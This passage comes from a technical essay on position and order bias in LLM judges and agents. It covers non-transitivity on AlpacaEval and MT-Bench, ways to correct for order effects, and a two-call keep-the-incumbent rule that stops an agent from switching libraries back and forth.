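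A chooser that stays after every success and switches after every failure would produce many such sequences. If it starts with the better option, A, it switches to B with probability 0.2 and then back to A with probability 0.8, so 16% of three-choice runs go from A to B to A. Each choice depends only on the latest result. An agent behaves similarly when it drops a library after one failed test and drops the replacement after another.

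Psychologists often add a hidden change to this kind of task, so that the better option becomes the worse one partway through. They call this reversal learning, where "reversal" refers to the payoffs, not the choices. More switches are then reasonable, because a failure may mean that the options have traded places. An experimenter has to account for the chance of such a change before calling a switch unwarranted.

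A task with repeated choices between two options can record a complete return, which the shopping experiments can't. To test for order effects as well, the experimenter would have to change the order of the options between steps and check whether switches follow the order when the odds don't favour switching.

### Comparing a draft with its replacement

Agents also make repeated choices when they revise their own work. In a common design, a model writes a new version of a text or program, and the same model or another one compares it with the current version. If the new version wins, it replaces the current one and the process repeats. Otherwise, the loop stops.

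When an agent keeps revising its work until a judge prefers the current version to the new one, the order in which the prompt shows the two versions can determine how long the loop runs. If all versions are equally good and the judge picks the new one with probability q each time, the loop accepts an average of q/(1 − q) new versions before it stops.

Given the last-position biases that Zhang and colleagues estimated on news summaries, a loop that always put the new version second would accept about three pointless rewrites with GPT-4o-mini as judge and about 110 with Claude Haiku 4.5. With the same judges and drafts but the new version first, both loops would usually stop at the first comparison. This calculation assumes that comparisons are independent, and a bias measured on summaries may not carry over to code.

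A revision loop like this doesn't restore an abandoned draft, because each comparison is between the current draft and a new one. It therefore can't alternate between two drafts, unlike the agent in the calculation whose incumbent always came first. To return to an earlier draft, the loop would need to keep its old drafts and offer them again as challengers.

The drafts can still return to an earlier decision even if no two drafts are identical. For example, the first draft of a project plan might use Drizzle, the second Prisma and the third Drizzle again. If the judge accepts each new draft mainly because of its position, the agent has reversed its choice of library without ever being asked to choose between the two directly. Finding reversals in such a loop therefore requires labelling each draft by the decisions it contains, not just checking for identical drafts.

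When a loop stops at the first rejection, researchers can't see what the agent would do if it reopened the question later. Running the loop for a fixed number of rounds lets them see this, but it also gives a biased judge more chances to replace a good version with a worse one.

### What a log would have to show

To settle whether an agent reverses because of order, an experimenter needs a record of every decision and not just the final product. For the Drizzle episode, a sufficient log would look like this:

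| Decision | Order of the new list | Earlier choices visible in the prompt | New evidence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drizzle, Prisma | None | None | Drizzle |
| 2 | Prisma, Drizzle | Drizzle | None | Prisma |
| 3 | Drizzle, Prisma | Drizzle, Prisma | None | Drizzle |

The last two columns establish that this is a reversal. The order column suggests a cause, and the record of earlier choices shows that the agent could see them. The experimenter should also save the full prompt at each step, because an old list may remain in the prompt after a new one is added.

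One such run wouldn't rule out noise as the cause. The experimenter would also need many runs with the list in a fixed order, to compare how often returns occur in each kind of run.

Reversals may be rare, so measuring them takes many runs. If 300 runs contain no reversal, the true rate is probably below 1%. An experimenter would need about 430 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the reversal rate from 5% with a fixed order to 10% with a changing one.

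The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a choice. An agent might write "Prisma looks better" in its notes but keep Drizzle installed, or install Prisma for a quick test without meaning to adopt it. Recording both the stated preference and the library the project uses would distinguish a passing thought from a switch that leads to a rewrite.

Finally, the experimenter has to choose whether to ask the agent to reconsider its choice or leave it to do so unprompted. Asking at set points produces enough decisions to analyse, but the request may suggest that something is wrong with the current choice. Letting the agent work undisturbed avoids that problem and shows how often it reconsiders by itself, but in many runs it never does.

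## Correction tests: what removing order dependence removes

A log can show that an agent's switches followed the order of the list, but something else may have changed at the same time. In a correction test, the experimenter counts inconsistent choices, removes the influence of order and counts again. If order caused the inconsistencies, they should disappear. Any that remain have another cause, unless the correction was incomplete.

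The most detailed tests of this kind look at cycles over three options, not reversals between two. The logic is the same, because order can turn a consistent ranking into a cycle. Suppose a judge values answers A, B and C at 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and adds 0.4 to whichever it reads first. If every prompt lists the answers alphabetically, then

- A beats B, by 0.4 to 0.3;
- B beats C, by 0.7 to 0.6;
- C beats A, by 0.6 to 0.4.

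The judge has one ranking and no noise, yet its verdicts form a cycle. If the experimenter shows each pair in both orders and averages the values, every answer gets the same bonus of 0.2, and the verdicts return to C over B over A. Using a fixed order doesn't remove the cycle, since the alphabetical order produced it. A fixed order may also have caused some of the violations that Wasson and colleagues found in moral choices.

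### Cycles on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of about 800 instructions. A judge compares each model's answers with those of one baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo, and the models are ranked by how often they win. If the judge's preferences are not transitive, a different baseline can produce a different ranking. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now several generations old.

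The researchers chose four sets of three models. For each instruction, the judge compared all three pairs of answers at temperature 0, twice in each order. They averaged the judge's probability for each answer over the four calls and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. The table shows the share of instructions on which the three results were not transitive.

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
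|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly better, two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two close, one clearly worse | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, violations were most common among closely matched models, as position flips are. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern. Order affected at least one of its three comparisons on over 96% of instructions, so the model had little ability to tell the answers apart.

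Xu and colleagues' percentages include both full cycles and cases in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Even a sensible judge would produce such cases if it couldn't detect small differences, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Without the tie band, the percentages were between 0.25% and 2.86% for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.25% and 1.99% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of the violations in the table therefore involve near-ties. Averaging over both orders creates many of these near-ties; for example, a judge that always picks the first answer ends up near 0.5 on every pair.

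The researchers measured the effect of the correction by repeating the analysis with one random order per pair. GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive share was 17% to 44% lower with both orders than with one. The reduction was smallest for the three close models, where it implies a fall from about 10.2% to 8.5%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, showing both orders slightly increased the share because so many of its opposed verdicts averaged out to ties. Order may not account for all of GPT-4-Turbo's reduction, because the corrected score also averages more calls, which reduces noise, although there should be little noise at temperature 0.

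Cycles were much rarer in overall win rates. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of responses in both orders, its win rates for 20 models contained no cycle. A cycle appeared when it judged each pair only once, in a random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. Averaging over hundreds of instructions hides most inconsistencies, but an agent choosing a library makes one decision at a time, so averaging doesn't help it.

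### What both orders left behind

For the three close models, 68 instructions were still non-transitive after averaging. The judge had flipped on at least one pair in 67 of them. About 11% of the instructions with a flip were still non-transitive, compared with one of the 217 without a flip.

Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to non-transitivity but isn't its only cause, since violations also occur where no verdict flipped. One case in 217 is weak evidence for another cause. The other 67 cases are harder to interpret. Averaging should have cancelled a position bias that helped both answers equally, so either the bias was uneven or something else contributed. A flip also indicates that two answers are close, and close answers are more prone to ties and noise. The flips may therefore have occurred on the difficult instructions without causing the violations.

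Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, describe a cause that has nothing to do with order. Suppose a judge compares three answers on three criteria and prefers whichever answer wins on at least two:

| Answer | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

A beats B on rigour and vividness, B beats C on rigour and richness, and C beats A on vividness and richness. No reordering of the prompt removes this cycle.

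Yu and colleagues also ran a newer version of the AlpacaEval test with Qwen2.5-Max, a 2025 model from Alibaba, as the judge. It compared answers from seven models in both orders, and a disagreement between the orders counted as a tie. On average, 68.0% of the answers belonged to a group linked by a loop of preferences. That is about eight times the figure for GPT-4-Turbo, but the two aren't directly comparable, because this one is a share of answers rather than instructions, and a group can contain all seven answers. Ties also count as links in both directions, so one clear preference and two ties are enough to close a loop.

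The researchers then trained a small Qwen judge on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. When they first removed the verdicts that conflicted with a consistent ranking, about a fifth of the data, the share of the small judge's answers that were in loops fell from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing a random fifth had much less effect. Better training data can therefore reduce the inconsistency that remains after swapping, but it did not eliminate it here.

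A second replication shows how much the result depends on how the two orders are combined. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on sets of three answers from MT-Bench. They either took a verdict from each order and counted a disagreement as a tie, or averaged the probabilities from both orders and then took a single verdict.

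| Judge | Non-transitive, separate verdicts | Non-transitive, averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no reasoning | 21.8% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | 23.4% | 4.0% |

Both methods use the same two orders, but separate verdicts left roughly four to nine times as many violations. Most of the excess probably comes from treating disagreements between them as ties, since this measure also counts ties that don't fit a ranking. The newer and stronger judge is far more consistent than the small one by either method.

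### Reasoning and permission to tie

Step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity, which would be unexpected if position bias were the main source of the violations. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo reason before judging the three close models, the number of instructions without a flip rose from 217 to 301, but the number of non-transitive instructions also rose, from 68 to 153. Without the tie band, the number of non-transitive instructions rose from 23 to 47.

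Wang and colleagues also found more violations with reasoning, but they report that reasoning makes severe position bias more common. The two results on bias are compatible because they use different measures. For GPT-4o on MT-Bench, the average gap between the probabilities in the two orders was 0.108 with reasoning and 0.132 without. The average squared gap, which gives more weight to large gaps, was 0.100 with reasoning and 0.056 without. The two figures with reasoning are nearly equal, so almost every gap must be close to 0 or 1. This means that with reasoning, GPT-4o usually either gave the same verdict in both orders or reversed it completely.

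Wang and colleagues attribute this to sharpening: once a model has written an argument for one answer, it gives that answer nearly all the probability. This may also be why reasoning increases non-transitivity. If a judge is nearly certain each time, averaging its verdicts can only produce a clear win or a tie, which loses the slight preferences that would have ranked close answers. Sharpening also makes an agent's confidence after reasoning a poor sign that it would make the same choice if the options were swapped. However, all these judges reasoned because they were prompted to, and newer models trained to reason may behave differently.

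Another possible remedy is to let the judge declare a tie, so that it doesn't have to pick a winner when it has no preference. The measured effect depends on how one counts. With reasoning, allowing ties raised the number of non-transitive instructions in the AlpacaEval test from 47 to 92 without the tie band, but lowered it from 153 to 144 with the band. It also reduced the number of instructions without a flip from 301 to 210. For Qwen2.5-Max, allowing ties raised the share of answers in loops on all five test sets, from an average of 68.0% to 76.6%. Part of that increase is automatic, because every tie adds links between answers. None of these results suggests that a judge reliably uses "tie" for the pairs on which it is indifferent.

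Giving GPT-4-Turbo a checklist of criteria reduced violations only slightly, from 68 to 64. When combined with reasoning, the checklist increased violations from 153 to 177.

### Estimating the order effect and subtracting it

Another way to correct for order is to estimate its effect and subtract it, rather than cancel it by averaging. In DIAL, Cai and colleagues fit the logistic model behind the calculation, with a score for each option and one order effect, b, for each judge. They then discard b and rank the options by their scores.

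Suppose an agent sees a single pair in both orders and picks Drizzle 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85. Half their difference is the order effect, b = 1.52, and half their sum is the preference, d = 0.68. Without the order effect, the agent would pick Drizzle 66% of the time, rather than the 60% that comes from averaging the two percentages.

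A single pair has to appear in both orders to separate b from d, but with three or more options, b can be estimated without repeating a pair. The judge from the start of this section has margins, treated here as log-odds, of 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. The values of the answers cancel around the loop, so the margins add up to the bonus for coming first, which is 0.4.

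More generally, suppose we go around a loop of comparisons, adding 1 whenever the prompt listed the option we are moving from before the one we are moving to, and subtracting 1 whenever it listed them the other way round. We can estimate b from the loop if the total isn't zero. A loop of three comparisons always works, because three terms of +1 or −1 can't add up to zero. If each model is compared only with the baseline, and in only one order, there are no loops and b can't be estimated.

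Because the loop method assumes that the judge has a single ranking, it attributes all inconsistency to order and can't test whether order was responsible. Testing that requires presenting each pair in both orders. The experimenter can then remove the order effect b within each pair, and any remaining cycle must come from something else.

Cai and colleagues tested the correction on five order-sensitive judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5. When only 5% of comparisons appeared in the swapped order, a pooled ranking that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences. The corrected rankings stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that responded only to position.

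This is good evidence that the method can recover a ranking from many judgments, but a single decision by an agent is harder to correct. DIAL uses one order effect per judge, but the effect varied with the task in the swap tests. If a model picks the first option every time, the estimate of b grows without limit and the data contain no preference to recover.

### Keeping the incumbent on a tie

An agent can avoid reversals without estimating b. Whenever the agent reconsiders its library, the program makes two separate calls with prompts that differ only in the order of the options. If both answers name the same library, the agent uses it. If they differ, the program treats the result as a tie and the agent keeps its incumbent. The first decision has no incumbent, so a tie there needs another rule, such as a random draw.

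Here is the Drizzle episode again, for an agent that always picks whichever library comes first:

| Decision | Order of the new list | Choice from one call | Answers from two calls | Choice under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drizzle, Prisma | Drizzle | Drizzle and Prisma | Drizzle, by random draw |
| 2 | Prisma, Drizzle | Prisma | Drizzle and Prisma | Drizzle, the incumbent |
| 3 | Drizzle, Prisma | Drizzle | Drizzle and Prisma | Drizzle, the incumbent |

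The rule takes six calls instead of three and prevents both rewrites. It works for any noise-free agent, as long as only the order changes. If position outweighs the agent's preference, the two answers always differ, so the agent never switches. When the preference is stronger, both answers name the preferred library, and the agent switches at most once.

The rule also stops an agent with a last-position bias from switching endlessly when its current library is always listed first, because each library now comes first in one of the two calls. If earlier lists are still in the prompt, the program has to reorder those as well, or ask both questions in fresh prompts without them.

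### What the rule leaves

*Sampling noise* can still cause a reversal, but both answers now have to go against the incumbent. With p₁ and p₂ again as the chances of picking Drizzle when it comes first and second, the agent drops Drizzle with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) and drops Prisma with probability p₁p₂. Whichever library it starts with, the chance of a reversal in three decisions is

p₁p₂(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

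The table compares this with other policies, both for an agent that always picks the first library and for the agent that picks Drizzle 90% or 30% of the time. The values are calculated rather than measured, assuming that the calls are independent and the model cannot see the earlier choice.

| Policy | Calls per decision | Reversals, always picks first | Reversals, 90% or 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
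| One call, random order | 1 | 25% | 24% |
| One call, fixed order | 1 | 0% | 9% with Drizzle first, 21% with Prisma first |
| Two calls in the same random order, keep the incumbent if they differ | 2 | 25% | 11% |
| Two calls in opposite orders, keep the incumbent if they differ | 2 | 0% | 1.9% |

The third policy, a control, makes as many calls as the rule and also needs two matching answers to switch, but it doesn't swap the options. For the noisy agent, it cuts reversals from 24% to 11%, so about half of the rule's benefit comes from asking twice and the rest from swapping the order. If the rule were compared only with a single call, the whole improvement would seem to come from swapping the order.

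Under the rule, noise can produce a reversal in at most 1 in 16 runs of three decisions. The rate reaches that maximum when every answer is a coin toss. An agent that answers this way switches at a quarter of its later decisions, so over ten decisions its chance of returning to an abandoned library rises to 70%.

*Changed wording* can make the rule fail completely, because both calls use the same wording. Suppose that the preference for Drizzle is d = 0.5, the position bias is b = 1 and the effect of the wording is w = 2. If a summary favours Prisma, the sum is −0.5 with Drizzle first and −2.5 with Drizzle second, so both answers are Prisma and the agent switches. If the next summary favours Drizzle, both answers are Drizzle and the agent switches back. Each switch looks well founded because the two calls agree.

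Weaker wording effects are less of a problem. In the earlier example with d = 1, b = 0.7 and w = 0.7, the agent reversed in 19% of runs because order and wording together sometimes outweighed the preference for Drizzle. Under the rule this never happens, since the wording can't outweigh the preference when Drizzle comes first. To guard against stronger wording effects, the program would also have to vary the wording between calls, which takes more calls.

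An agent may also keep *a worse incumbent*. In the example from Yin and colleagues, the agent values Prisma 0.1 more than Drizzle but adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. It therefore always picks the first option, so its answers in the two orders differ, and if it starts with Drizzle, it never switches to Prisma.

A noisy agent is less likely to stay stuck. Over many decisions under the rule, the share of time it spends on Drizzle approaches σ(2d), and the position bias cancels out. For the agent that picks Drizzle 90% or 30% of the time, depending on the order, this share is 79%, compared with 60% for a single call in random order. But the agent has to switch to reach that share, and each switch requires a rewrite.

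Treating every disagreement as a tie also discards information. Wang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. With reasoning and a prompt that allowed ties, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.7% when disagreements between the orders counted as ties worth half a point, and 73.1% when the researchers averaged the two orders' probabilities before choosing an answer. The two methods can differ only on pairs where the orders disagree, so those pairs still contained a usable preference. GPT-4o improved only from 88.1% to 88.4%.

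An agent based on a weak model would therefore lose more from the rule than one based on a strong model. If the program can read the model's probabilities, it could average them and switch only when the challenger leads by a set margin. The agent could then leave a clearly worse incumbent, although a narrow margin would also allow more switches caused by noise.

### Fixing the order instead

Another option is to always list the libraries alphabetically, which needs only one call per decision. As in the calculation, this keeps a noise-free agent from reversing its choice as long as the wording stays the same.

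But the bias still determines the choice. An agent with a strong first-position bias would pick Drizzle over Prisma in every new project, because D comes before P. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem, since the agent would give the same answer each time. Under the keep-the-incumbent rule, a random draw settles such ties at the first decision, so neither library has a systematic advantage across projects.

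A fixed order can also cause an unnecessary rewrite. If a user's project already uses Prisma and the options are listed alphabetically, an agent that favours the first position would move the project to Drizzle at the first opportunity and stay there. The agent never switches back, so this isn't a reversal, but the user's project is still rewritten because of the listing order. If the agent were called twice with the options in opposite orders, its answers would differ and the project would keep Prisma.
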